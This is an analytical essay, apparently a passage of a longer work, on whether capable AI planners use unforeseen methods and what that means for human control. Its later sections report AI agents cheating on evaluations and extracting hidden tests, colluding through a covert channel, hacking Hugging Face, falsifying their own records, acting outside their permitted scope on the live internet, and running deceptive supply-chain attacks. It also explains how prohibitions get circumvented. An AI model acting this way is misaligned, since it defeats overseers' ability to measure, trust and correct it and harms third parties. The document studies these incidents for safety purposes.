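Chess meets the first condition but not the second. Nobody can find all the best strategies, yet anyone can see that a bishop will never leave the colour of its starting square, whoever is playing. Writers disagree about whether this makes chess rich. AISafety.info's *What is Vinge's principle?* requires only one of the conditions, and gives chess as an example of the first and geopolitics as an example of the second. In *Logical game*, Yudkowsky denies that chess is rich if play stays on the board. Requiring both conditions is more helpful here, because they match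 different steps of the argument. The first gives a better planner room to surprise people, as step 1 requires. Step 2 also requires the second, since without it people could still set limits on the surprises.

A rich domain needs more than a large number of possibilities. Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* also requires that more computing power lead to better solutions. Suppose someone has to guess a random 30-digit number, and a wrong guess reveals only that it is wrong. There are 10³⁰ possibilities, but a brilliant guesser has no advantage over a dull one. The brilliant guesser would do better to look for the piece of paper where somebody wrote the number down.

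Looking for the paper is a move outside the game, a distinction Yudkowsky draws by contrasting logical games with real ones. In logical chess, the universe contains only a board and two players, and the rules of chess are the laws of physics. In real chess, a player can also bribe the opponent, drug him, shoot him or rearrange the pieces while he is not looking. Arbital's *Almost all real-world domains are rich* adds that a player could sabotage the cameras so that the opponent appears to have cheated.

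Even noughts and crosses becomes more complicated when the opponent is a real person. Scientific American's *The Enduring Appeal of Tic-Tac-Toe* points out that a machine may win more often with reckless moves that set traps than with sound ones, which usually lead to a draw. A true master would study each opponent's likely mistakes. *Rich domain* therefore ranks real-world noughts and crosses above logical Go, and the human brain, the Internet and the real world above both.

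A messy environment is not enough to make a system general, however. Arbital's *Real-world domain* gives the example of a self-driving car, which has to cope with imperfect sensors, burst tyres and deer that wander into the road. A passenger cannot foresee these events, but the car responds to all of them by steering, accelerating or braking. If it instead ran a hedge fund and used the profits to hire a chauffeur, it would be acting in the real-world domain, and its possible responses would no longer be limited to a short list.

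A system that can act in several domains can also combine them. Arbital gives the example of a bee that can build a hive and a beaver that can build a dam, neither of which can watch the other and work out how to strengthen a dam with a honeycomb structure. Suppose a system knows ten domains, with 20 possible actions in each, and makes five-step plans. If every plan had to stay within one domain, there would be 10 × 20⁵ plans, or 32 million. If each step could come from any of the ten, there would be 200⁵, or 320 billion, ten thousand times as many. The knowledge needed to judge a mixed plan matters more than the number of plans, since most of them would be useless and chess alone has far more possible games. An expert in one domain may understand a single step but miss the purpose of the whole plan.

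### Weak and strong uncontainability

Cognitive uncontainability, the inability to hold all of an agent's strategies in mind, has a weak and a strong form. A novice who plays chess against a grandmaster faces the weak form. She will not think of most of his plans, but she knows every rule that determines whether they work. If he explained a plan, she could play it through on a second board and see that it ends in checkmate.

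Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* illustrates the strong form with an air conditioner. Someone in the eleventh century who wanted to cool his house might think of running cold river water over nearby surfaces. If a visitor from the future showed him a drawing of an air conditioner, he would not recognise it as a better answer. The machine works because a fluid heats up when a pump compresses it and cools when it expands, so it can absorb heat inside the house and release it outside. Without knowing this, or that electricity can drive the pump, he has no reason to expect the box to cool anything.

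*Strong uncontainability* defines an agent as strongly uncontainable if it can use causal processes that people cannot currently model. People might hear such an agent's exact strategy and still not expect it to work until someone taught them further facts. Someone reviewing a system's plans before it acts can check a plan of the weak kind, given enough time, as the novice did on her second board. A plan of the strong kind may look pointless, so a reviewer looking for dangerous plans would have little reason to stop it.

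An agent can be strongly uncontainable in one domain but not in another, and no agent can be strongly uncontainable in logical noughts and crosses. *Strong uncontainability* suggests human psychology as a likely domain for it, because the mind is complicated, much about it is unknown, and the ways people have already found to exploit it were often surprising. The article also argues from history that people in the tenth century could not have set limits on what people in the twentieth would do, although both belonged to the same species, and that it would be odd if the present generation were the first to know all the laws that matter.

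The historical comparison is good evidence that unknown facts can make predictions fail. It is weaker evidence about what one very intelligent system could do, because the twentieth century had factories and the results of a thousand more years of experiments, as well as good ideas. A system would need to obtain knowledge that people lack, either from their existing data or from its own experiments, before it could surprise them the way an air conditioner would have surprised people in the tenth century.

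### Unpredictable without being smarter

A proof shows that nobody can predict a smarter agent's every action, but in a rich domain people cannot always predict a system they outperform either. The system may search a part of the space of strategies that people find hard to think about, even if it does worse than they do overall. According to Arbital, most anecdotes about surprising AI behaviour fit this description.

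Arbital's *Infrahuman, par-human, superhuman, efficient, optimal* uses the term "infrahuman" for a program that is definitely weaker than its operators but can still find some surprising moves. Its example is the chess programs of 1986 compared with a human master, who could be surprised by a move but not by the result of the game. The American Mathematical Society's *Looking ahead* describes the difference in method that makes such moves possible. People use imagination and experience to restrict themselves to plausible moves, while computers quickly explore a much wider range, including many lines that a person would consider a waste of time. Most of these lines are a waste of time, but now and then one contains a good move that people had ruled out too early.

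According to Arbital, an AI system could in principle have general intelligence below the human level, even though no animal does. An operator may therefore face a system with an open-ended range of means before he faces one that plans better than he does. Deep Blue's programmers could at least assume that an odd move was probably good, because the program was strong, but an odd move by a weaker system may simply be a mistake.

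### Degrees of generality

How general a system is in practice depends on what it can plan competently and what it can act on. A program that trades shares on every exchange in the world has wide access, but it can only buy and sell. A language model, an AI system trained on very large amounts of text, may be competent in chemistry, law and programming even though it can only write replies.

Even a reply is less bounded than a chess move, because a person may read it and act on it. Developers can extend the model's reach much further with a few additions. If the model can run the code it writes, its output takes effect before anyone has read it. If its memory lasts between sessions, it can continue a plan it started the week before. If it has network access, it can use any service that accepts requests from a computer. Its developers then can't list its possible actions even in principle,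 because other people keep adding new services.

In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) treats generality, autonomy (independence of action) and intelligence (competence at cognitive tasks) as three properties that can vary separately. He reported in March 2025 that general-purpose systems such as ChatGPT and Claude matched typical people across a wide variety of tasks, and experts in some domains, but still lagged in autonomy, including flexible long-range planning. He described the systems of that time as capable but narrow, general but in need of constant human oversight, or autonomous but limited in scope. The leading companies were already putting their resources into removing these limits, and had informally named 2025 the "year of the agent". Agents that browse the web and run their own code have since become ordinary commercial products, so his description of general systems under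 constant oversight is out of date.

The narrow end of the scale is hard to define, because every program runs on a physical computer and, as Yudkowsky observes, everything in the universe constantly interacts with everything else. Even a pebble thrown on Earth pulls on the Moon. He therefore uses imaginary games as his example of an indisputably narrow domain. But Arbital adds that nobody could use the pebble to steer the Moon, because no planner could isolate an effect that it could control. Similarly, Deep Blue's circuits gave off heat that affected the room, but the program was still narrow because it chose its outputs by searching through moves and comparing only their effects on the position on the board.

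This defence works less well if the designers select a system by its measured performance in the physical world. *Rich domain* mentions an evolutionary algorithm that used transistors to form a radio, although the algorithm had no concept of radio. A selection process can use any physical effect that improves the score, even if nothing in the system represents it.

### What a capable planner cannot do

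Arbital claims only that almost all real-world domains are rich, or may be, as far as anyone knows. More exactly, it claims that every superintelligence whose options are more complicated than those of a machine that answers questions about mathematical provability has at least some minimum probability, well short of certainty, of being uncontainable. Even such a superintelligence would be limited in what it could do, for several reasons.

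Known physical law rules out some strategies. In his Effective Altruism Forum essay *What can superintelligent ANI tell us about superintelligent AGI?*, Ted Sanders argues that a superintelligence would need energy from some natural source and that Carnot's limit on efficiency would apply to its heat engines. He therefore expects its inventions to look familiar. He thinks a superintelligence that had to increase paperclip production would recommend good equipment, economies of scale and factories near their materials, much as a management consultant would.

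Laws of this kind usually limit results more than they identify methods. Conservation of energy implies that a machine needs a source of power, but not which source it will use. *Strong uncontainability* gives the example that chemistry is understood well enough for people to be confident that no agent will turn lead into gold with non-radioactive chemical reagents. The restriction to such reagents is essential because nuclear reactions can turn lead into gold. A chemist who knew everything about reagents but nothing about atomic nuclei would have correctly ruled out the chemical method, but wrongly concluded that lead could not be turned into gold at all.

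Sanders also uses chess as evidence that superhuman play need not be alien. AlphaZero, a program that DeepMind trained in 2017 without any human games, rediscovered openings that people had played for centuries. Experts could see the point of most of its moves and understood many of the others after playing out a few variations. It also lost 24 of 1,200 games against Stockfish, another chess program. Extrapolating from the estimated value of a pawn, Sanders calculates that a grandmaster should easily beat AlphaZero if it starts without its queen. The handicap would reduce its rating from about 3,500 to about 1,500, against 2,500 for the grandmaster.

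Yudkowsky replied to Sanders that weaker minds are at a greater disadvantage in more complicated and less well-known domains, and that chess is much closer to noughts and crosses than to the real world. Another reader pointed to Go, where the best programs play openings that people in 2015 thought were bad, and human players have since adopted them. The three games fit Yudkowsky's claim, since a superhuman player reveals nothing new in noughts and crosses, a little in chess and more in Go, but they are a small sample from which to generalize to the real world. A different reader suggested that extra intelligence might bring diminishing returns sooner in a complicated domain. Yudkowsky had said that present-day Russia could easily defeat the whole eleventh-century world, and this reader asked whether 200 people with modern knowledge and no equipment could do the same.

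Chaos is one reason to expect diminishing returns. In a chaotic system, small uncertainties grow exponentially until prediction fails. Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, give the example of weather simulations, which are less accurate than historical averages after about ten days. Heninger (2023) calculated that the uncertainty in a pinball's position grows about fivefold each time the ball hits a disk. An uncertainty that starts at the size of an atom is as large as the disks after 12 bounces. Someone who measures the ball's starting position five times more accurately can predict only one more bounce.

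In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, the computer scientists Barak and Edelman infer that plans with many branching moves and countermoves are far less useful in the real world than in chess. They expect AI systems to have their main advantage in short-term work that people can evaluate on its merits. They also argue that a long-term AI planner should be compared with people assisted by short-term AI systems, not with people alone.

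Critics reply that a planner does not have to predict a chaotic system to get what it wants. *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* gives the example of a double pendulum that rapid vibration can hold upright, even though its swing is chaotic. The article adds that a simple version of the argument from chaos would also show that humans cannot plan. A commenter on *Superintelligence is not omniscience*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, similarly argues that a good planner would choose plans that do not depend on predicting unpredictable things.

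This exchange is mainly about how much a planner could achieve, but it also has mixed implications for how well people can foresee the planner's means. Chaos makes long, fragile plans less attractive, which leaves people fewer plans to consider. It also favours plans that the system corrects as it goes along. Because those corrections depend on events that nobody can predict, the later steps of such a plan may be harder to foresee than those of a rigid one.

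Lack of data, time or access also limits any planner, and people can sometimes impose these limits themselves. Lawfare's *Myth of the AI Oracle* points out that even powerful computers struggle to predict complex environments, partly because the data may be missing, corrupted or legally off limits, as with much information about North Korea. Sanders expects a superintelligence asked for a fusion power plant would have to run imperfect simulations and then experiments. Somebody would have to provide the time and equipment for those experiments.

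A severe enough restriction could make a domain narrow even for a system with general abilities. Arbital describes an approach to building question-answering machines that aims at this, provided people know the restriction has worked. That is hard to know, because the machine's answers must reach a human reader to be useful, which brings in human psychology, and because its hardware may interact with its surroundings in ways nobody has thought of. *Strong uncontainability* leaves open whether, under the best conditions and without any rich output channel, people could reasonably be closer to 20% or to 80% confident that they had contained such a machine.

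## Unforeseen methods in AI systems so far

Steps 1 and 2 of the argument also need evidence from existing systems, because the real world may be rich even if none of those systems makes much use of that richness. There is plenty of such evidence, but accounts of it often fail to distinguish between several kinds of surprise. Suppose a company uses a program to cut its delivery costs. The managers are surprised at its method if it finds savings in a way none of them had considered, and at its capability if they had expected it to find none. They are surprised at its goal if its choices lower the figure in the accounts while the real costs rise. Only surprise at a method directly supports step 1, but one event can involve all three kinds.

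### Early cases

In March 2016, DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played Lee Sedol, one of the strongest Go players. Its 37th move in the second game looked like a mistake to some commentators, and its model of human play estimated about a 1 in 10,000 chance that a person would choose it. AlphaGo won that game, and the match by four games to one. It was pursuing the expected goal of winning, but the move was an unexpected method. The match result also showed an unexpected capability, because many professionals had thought Lee would win.

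*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune et al., 2020) collects stories from researchers who breed programs by keeping the best performers of each generation and varying them. One team wanted a six-legged robot to walk with its feet touching the ground as little as possible, and assumed that some contact was necessary. The algorithm found a gait in which the robot lay on its back and walked on its elbows. Another team had programs play five-in-a-row against each other on an unlimited board. One program evolved to place its pieces extremely far away, which made its opponents run out of memory and crash. Yudkowsky would call this a move in the real game rather than the logical one.

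*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider et al., 2019) describes simulated agents that OpenAI trained to play hide-and-seek over hundreds of millions of rounds. The hiders learned to build shelters out of boxes, the seekers learned to climb in with ramps, and the hiders then learned to lock the ramps in place. After that, the seekers began to ride on top of boxes to reach the shelters, which the researchers had not known their simulated physics allowed.

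DeepMind's *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a list of about 60 cases of specification gaming, in which a system satisfied the stated measure of success in a way its designers did not intend. This is also called reward hacking when the system learned the behaviour in training. In one case, researchers wanted a robot arm to stack a red brick on a blue one and rewarded it for the height of the red brick's underside, but the arm turned the red brick upside down instead.

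The classification of the brick case depends on what the researchers thought the arm's goal was. If they thought its choices tended to raise the underside of the brick, they failed to foresee only its method. If they thought it was learning to stack, they were also wrong about its goal. Nearly all the later cases have the same ambiguity, because a system that exploits a test scores well without doing what the test's designers intended.

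These collections establish that even simple systems can find methods their makers did not foresee, but not how often it happens, because nobody counted the training runs. Sixty cases in 600 runs would mean that one run in ten went wrong, while sixty in six million would mean one in 100,000. Researchers are also more likely to remember and retell the funny cases than the dull ones.

### How often models cheat in tests

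The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has since measured how often models cheat on one kind of task. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, covers tests in which a model has to find a "flag", a string of letters and numbers hidden in a simulated computer system. The model may hack, but only within a defined scope, and none of its instructions encourage cheating. AISI counted an action as cheating if it fell outside that scope or broke an explicit rule. A second language model read the record of each run and marked any attempts to cheat.

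Every frontier model tested by Britain's safety institute (AISI) cheated in some runs. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reported a rate of 14.1% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4, and Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reported 12.6% for the later GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI regards its rates as lower bounds because the monitor may have missed some attempts.

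AISI found no clear tendency for the rate of cheating to rise or fall with capability, and concluded that the way developers train a model matters a good deal. This does not directly test step 1, which implies that better planners should surprise people more, because AISI measured cheating rather than unforeseen methods. Some models searched the internet for the solution, which was easy to foresee, and AISI counted this the same way as an ingenious attack on the test software. It did not count unexpected solutions within the rules. AISI does expect more capable models to find cheats that are harder to detect, even if they cheat no more often.

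In one of the most striking cases, the testers had accidentally configured a task so that nobody could solve it, and the model kept looking for other ways to get the flag. Eventually it ran code on an outside service in an attempt to reach AISI's own evaluation systems, which set off a security alert but did no damage. The testers' error helps explain why the model cheated, because a planner that has no legitimate route to its goal and does not stop will end up trying illegitimate ones, but it does not explain why the model took a route that went well beyond the task.

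Models might also cheat because they misunderstand the rules. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, rejected this explanation for the reward hacking it had catalogued the year before. According to its *June–August 2025 progress report* (2025), the systems were aware that their behaviour went against users' intentions. AISI's evidence is more mixed. When its researchers asked models about their cheating, the models described it as wrong less than half the time. The models often produced no written reasoning about the act, and AISI thinks that some may have misunderstood what it allowed. In other runs, a model wrote that an action might be cheating and then took it. Those runs are better evidence of models using unforeseen methods to reach a goal, because the model had considered the rule and its choices still tended towards the flag.

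### GPT-5.6 Sol and the time-horizon test

Cheating can also leave testers unsure what a model is capable of. METR measures a model's time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time, based on how long the task would take a skilled person. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* describes the test as more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. METR (2026) reported in June that it had detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had run in the same software set-up. In some runs the model obtained information about hidden tests, and in one task it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. The estimate of its time horizon depended on how METR treated the runs in which it cheated.

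| How METR treats runs with cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts them as failures (its usual practice) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discards them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts them as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, and the upper end of the middle interval is more than five years of full-time work. Scoring the cheating runs as either failures or successes requires an assumption about what the model would have done if it had not cheated. METR's usual practice of counting them as failures gives the model no credit for tasks it might have been able to solve honestly. Counting them as successes treats finding the answer as equivalent to working it out. Discarding the runs avoids both assumptions, but it left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most to the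 estimate.

METR did not consider any of the figures robust. It judged from other benchmarks and the long-term trend that the model was not far ahead of its competitors. It also warned that the instructions and the wording of a task can affect how often a model cheats. A lower rate in a later model would not necessarily be good news, because METR could not rule out that the later model had learned to avoid detection. The individual cheats surprised people at most by their method, but together they left one of the most experienced testing organisations unable to estimate the model's abilities to within a factor of twenty.

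### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face is a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. In July 2026, during a test of their hacking ability, a large number of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out long series of actions without supervision, broke into its servers. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) recounts that OpenAI did not know they were doing this. OpenAI later let two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, examine the records. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), reconstructs the events of 7 to 13 July from about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files.

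OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents, running on several models, and meant to keep them isolated from one another. Each agent had to break into a piece of software through a specified weakness. Some tasks were impossible because the weakness did not allow a break-in, which the test's designers had not realised. Agents with impossible tasks began to look for ways to cheat, and some of them discovered that they could leave messages for each other. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents were using this channel, and about 1,200 had used it by 13 July.

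The agents soon worked out the answers the test required. But they had read the paper describing the test, and concluded that the scorer would also check how they had obtained each answer and fail them for cheating. OpenAI's version of the test did not include that check, so they could have submitted the answers and passed. Instead they spent several days trying to defeat the check they expected. About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly to look for clues about how the scorer worked. In the week the investigators studied, the agents never found a general way to fool the scorer.

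The agents divided up this work. One sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the channel while it was active. Others recruited agents that had little budget left and pressed them to try experiments that would probably ruin the recruits' chance of passing. Some agents also falsified parts of the records of their own actions, although the investigators found only small-scale tests of this, in about 7% of the transcripts. Wijk and colleagues judge that the group achieved things that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have, even with much more time. The group's capability was therefore a surprise, as well as its method, and testing one agent at a time would miss that capability.

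It is harder to decide whether the agents' goals were also surprising. An agent that pursues only its own passing score should not give up that score to help others. In the written reasoning that Wijk and colleagues examined, agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, but joined because it would help the group and because they were generally inclined to help their peers. But many of the recruits had already seen an answer in a way they expected to disqualify them, so they had little to lose. The pursuit of a high score explains much of what happened, but probably not all of it.

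Even people who could read the agents' messages needed weeks to establish the purpose of the attack. The Decoder's July article *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* repeated OpenAI's early account, in which the agents broke in to steal solutions. The August investigation found that the agents were more interested in the scorer, since many of them were already confident that their tasks had no solution.

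A few of the 700 agents found a way into Hugging Face and shared it, and the rest followed. Of 533 agents that had been on the channel for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% joined in quickly. Their choices were far from independent, so the incident is closer to one unforeseen plan with many participants than to hundreds of unforeseen plans. The channel also had a precedent, as OpenAI's technical report dates the first "unexpected" communication between its agents to May.

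The test was partly to blame. In the LessWrong discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, one reader cited an estimate that 30 to 40% of the target programs were impossible to break into as specified, and pointed out that impossible tasks are a standard way to provoke reward hacking. The same reader called for the test to be retired. Others objected to the terms of the investigation. The researchers had six days on OpenAI's premises and a fixed list of seven questions, and they could not run the unreleased model most heavily involved. They also had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could redact non-public information, though the researchers say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note otherwise.

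### Actions outside the permitted scope

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had similar trouble on a smaller scale when its models took unauthorised action on the open internet in four incidents during hacking tests. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but the testers had connected it to the internet by mistake. Anthropic then searched its records for other cases. Claude reviewed 9.2 million transcripts that a first scan had flagged for signs of internet access, and found the same four incidents and nothing else of similar severity. One outside partner had built all four tests, so if the search can be trusted, the severe cases were rare and came from a single faulty source. Attacking a real company after being told that it is simulated also doesn't show much inventiveness.

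AISI had an incident of its own on 28 July. It was comparing two simulated networks, and ran seven models on them for a total of 122 runs. In ten of those runs, an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 was responsible for most of this activity. AISI had provided internet access so that the agents could download tools, but OpenAI notes that nobody had told them explicitly what they could and could not use it for. AISI accepted that its own design choices had partly enabled the behaviour. Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing* quotes AISI's statement that the agents' actions "were to an extent and severity we did not anticipate".

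In September AISI tested whether OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, would carry out supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker tampers with software that other people's systems depend on. The tests were simulations that put no real system at risk, and the filters that normally block such activity were switched off. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), Astra went outside the scope of its task and completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of its runs, and GPT-5.5 never did. Astra invented identities to deceive software developers and posted comments from fake accounts to dispute accurate security reviews.

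AISI then rewrote the instructions to state that only the listed local systems were in scope. Astra still occasionally completed an attack, so unclear wording cannot be the whole explanation. Astra often asked for permission first, and an automated reply told it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. The main weakness of the results is that Astra may have behaved differently because it noticed signs of a simulation.

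By September a supply-chain attack was no longer unforeseen, because AISI had seen one in July and knew what to look for. The 29.2% figure therefore measures how often a known method recurs. If the figure surprised anyone, it was because of what it suggested about the model's goal, since many people would expect a newer model to keep to its limits at least as well as an older one.

In OpenAI's own evaluations, Astra stayed within its authorised scope better than Sol did. OpenAI also simulated many of its internal coding tasks and flagged serious misbehaviour. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* gives the counts. The figures for the two models look very different from one setting to another.

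| Setting | What the testers counted | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's hacking tasks, July | Runs with any attempt to cheat | 12.6% | no figure |
| AISI's simulations, September | Runs with a complete supply-chain attack | 6.3% | 29.2% |
| OpenAI's simulated coding tasks | Serious flags per 100 tasks | 0.13 (73 in 54,218) | 0.06 (34 in 54,218) |

Both organisations may be right. Astra did worse than Sol when a tempting target lay just outside the scope of a hacking task, but better in ordinary programming work. A user can't tell from either figure how often Astra will overstep in another setting. OpenAI lists the models' awareness of being tested as one limitation of its evaluations.

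### A network with no planned way in

Most of these cases involve broken rules, which makes it hard to separate inventive planning from bad behavior. A test that AISI reported in December 2026 is closer to the situation in step 1. AISI had spent five months building a simulated company network called Zero Energy. Its earlier networks each contained a deliberate path for an attacker to find, but this one had none. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI predicted no model released in 2026 would break in. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every run it completed, and GPT-5.6 Sol in none.

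The testers told the models to gain administrative control of the company's research systems, but not how to do it. The models formed hypotheses about the network, designed experiments to check them, and built the tools they lacked. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range, NCSC urges orgs to revisit* (2026) adds that models had not behaved this way on any earlier AISI network. Half of GPT-6.2 Astra's runs took less than 15.4 hours, and the median cost was $168.

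The models' capability surprised AISI, which had already put a contrary prediction on record, so the surprise can't be attributed to hindsight. Their method was also surprising, since they found routes that, in AISI's words in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, "we did not intentionally place". Their goal was not surprising, because they did what the testers had asked. Anyone who had known they were capable of it could have predicted the outcome without knowing the route.

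Part of the models' route depended on a faulty setting in the network, which gave them a better starting position than AISI had intended and partly explains the result. The network also had no human defenders, and AISI had switched off one standard protection for technical reasons. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation. These caveats weaken the claim about the models' capability more than the claim that their method was unforeseen, because the network's builders had not noticed the faulty setting, and real networks contain such mistakes too.

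### Known types and new instances

People had predicted the general type of nearly all this behaviour. Anyone who read DeepMind's list in 2020 could have guessed that a capable model would eventually attack the scoring of a test. One reader of the Hugging Face investigation wrote on LessWrong that they had expected deceptive and ruthless behaviour in pursuit of an arbitrary goal, but not details such as agents recruiting others to sacrifice their own chances. Such predictions fall between the action level and the goal level. They help an engineer decide what to protect, but are much less useful for recognising the first steps of the next attack.

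People could also understand the methods afterwards. Go players came to appreciate move 37, and the investigators could explain why agents with impossible tasks ended up on Hugging Face's servers. No case on record clearly shows strong cognitive uncontainability, in which people would not recognise a winning strategy even if they saw it. The absence of such cases is weaker evidence than it seems, because people can only record the methods they notice, and they might mistake a method nobody understood for a malfunction or miss it entirely. Understanding what AI systems have done is also becoming expensive. Wijk and colleagues used about $400,000 worth of AI processing to study one week of activity, and they still do not know why a large fraction of the agents stopped at the same moment.

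Testers learn most from methods that a system has already used. AISI found that information from earlier incidents helped it assess how new models behave. It said that detecting failures not seen in any earlier model is an urgent and open technical question.

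## Which forms of human control depend on foreseeing plans

A machine can surprise people without escaping their control. A taxi passenger, for example, controls her journey without knowing the route, because she names the destination, notices if the taxi heads out of town, and can ask the driver to stop. Aguirre goes directly from unpredictability to loss of control when he asks how anyone can control something "that we can neither understand nor predict". His argument therefore requires step 3, the claim that much of people's control over machines depends on foreseeing the means they will use. Whether that claim is true depends on what control is and how people exercise it.

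### What control requires

Yampolskiy collected more than thirty definitions of the AI control problem, which set very different standards. One requires highly intelligent systems to remain "strictly under human control". Another requires only that an AI produce good outcomes when somebody runs it, which it could do without any human controlling it.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) criticizes much of the writing on the subject for never explaining what control is. It defines control as the ability to set goals that are plausibly attainable but not a foregone conclusion, and to achieve them reliably. By this definition, nobody controls the sunrise, which happens whatever people do, or a fair lottery, which no ticket-holder can win reliably. Control in this sense means getting what one wants, which takes more than power over other things, since a farmer who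 cannot cook goes hungry even after a great harvest.

Chin and colleagues think that anyone in control needs four things. She must be able to set and change goals. She needs a working control loop, which means sensing what is happening, deciding what to do, and intervening. She needs requisite variety, the cybernetic term for enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in the way. And the goals of anyone or anything acting for her must be close enough to her own.

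The taxi passenger meets all four requirements without predicting any turns. The first requirement explains why a good result is not enough for control. If the taxi would only ever go to the first address she gave, she would have lost control of it even if she liked the address.

Foresight still matters because it helps people prepare their responses. A railway engineer who knows every route a train can take can put a signal at each junction. Nobody can do the same for a general system with an open-ended range of means, so people may lack a response when they need one. How serious this is depends on the kind of control they are using and on the goal. Chin and colleagues let whoever sets the goal decide what "reliably" means, and a parcel company can accept a failure rate that would be intolerable at a nuclear power station.

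### Lists of forbidden actions

A list of forbidden actions depends on foresight more directly than any other kind of control, because it covers only the means its writers thought of. Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* describes what may happen when a capable planner meets such a list. Programmers give an AI the goal of human happiness, and at first it tells jokes and helps people take out the rubbish. As it becomes more capable, it plans to give people heroin. The programmers penalise any plan in which it does so, and it switches to cocaine. They ban the known drugs, and it plans research into a new one. They ban all forcible drugging by the AI, and it plans to build a separate machine to do the job, then to pay people to do it, and then to run an advertising campaign for heroin. After they ban the campaign, the AI goes back to taking out the rubbish and everything seems fine. Later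 it discovers how to make human brains produce their own opiates, and by then it is too capable for anyone to edit.

The system chooses the plan with the highest score *U*. The programmers change the score to *U* − *P*, where the penalty *P* is large for plans that fit the forbidden description and zero for all others. Plans very similar to the banned one usually score well for the same reasons, so the system tends to choose the most similar plan that avoids the penalty.

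This makes partial coverage much less useful than it sounds. Suppose 10,000 unacceptable plans score higher than the best acceptable one, and the programmers ban 9,900 of them. The system picks the highest-scoring plan available, so it will choose one of the remaining 100 every time. A system that picked at random from the 10,000 would choose one of those 100 only once in a hundred tries.

According to Arbital, the problem should arise only when the system searches for whatever satisfies its criterion, the domain is too rich for people to describe all the neighbours of a banned plan, and the designers could not state exactly what they value. In noughts and crosses, a programmer can ban the centre square and be sure that no other square is almost the centre. Chess is too rich for people to find every good move, but the programmer can define checkmate exactly and doesn't need to patch the definition.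 Firms show the same pattern when a government outlaws a profitable practice, often adopting the nearest one that is still legal.

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano commented on the article that a design of the form "maximise this, except for these bad solutions" looked so hopeless that he expected sensible developers to avoid it. The article's author thought that advanced systems would probably end up maximising something over a rich domain anyway. Developers might also train a system to work out the missing prohibitions from examples. *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* considers, but does not settle, whether enough sample patches would let an AI infer very different ones, such as a ban on imprisoning small children, without learning to manipulate the people who supply them. One reader argued that the people who patch present-day chatbots know their systems well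 enough to write fairly general patches. Another pointed to Douglas Lenat's program Eurisko, which devised strategies for a naval wargame and, when the rules changed, found a new strategy close to the old one. Either could be right, because a patch general enough for a chatbot may be too narrow for a system that searches harder.

Limited permissions avoid much of the difficulty. A company that gives a system no means of payment does not have to list all the bad purchases the system might make. But the system may still get the same result through somebody else. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) quotes a warning from OpenAI that an agent could use an email, which it is allowed to send, to persuade a person to do something the agent is not allowed to do. Anyone who sets permissions therefore has to consider what other people might do with the system's outputs. Permissions and prohibitions also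 fail if the system breaks them, as models did in several of the recorded incidents.

### Testing

Testers can run a system many times and count its failures without knowing how it will reach its goal, much as a car maker can crash-test cars without predicting where each piece of glass will land. The results cover only the situations they tried, so finding no failures proves less than people often assume.

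If a system fails with probability *p* on each run, independently of the other runs, the chance that *n* runs all succeed is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A tester who has seen *n* successes and no failures can find the largest *p* that would still give such a record a 1-in-20 chance by solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. For small *p*, the answer is very close to 3/*n*. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended this rule to surgeons reporting operations with no deaths or complications, and considered it accurate enough for more than 30 cases.

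| Test runs without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate per run | Failures this rate would produce in a million runs |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

After 3,000 runs without a failure, the tester cannot rule out about 1,000 failures in the first million uses, although the true failure rate may be zero. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that the rule is pessimistic, and that the pessimism builds up when people combine several such bounds. The bound is still a fair statement of what the tests alone can rule out.

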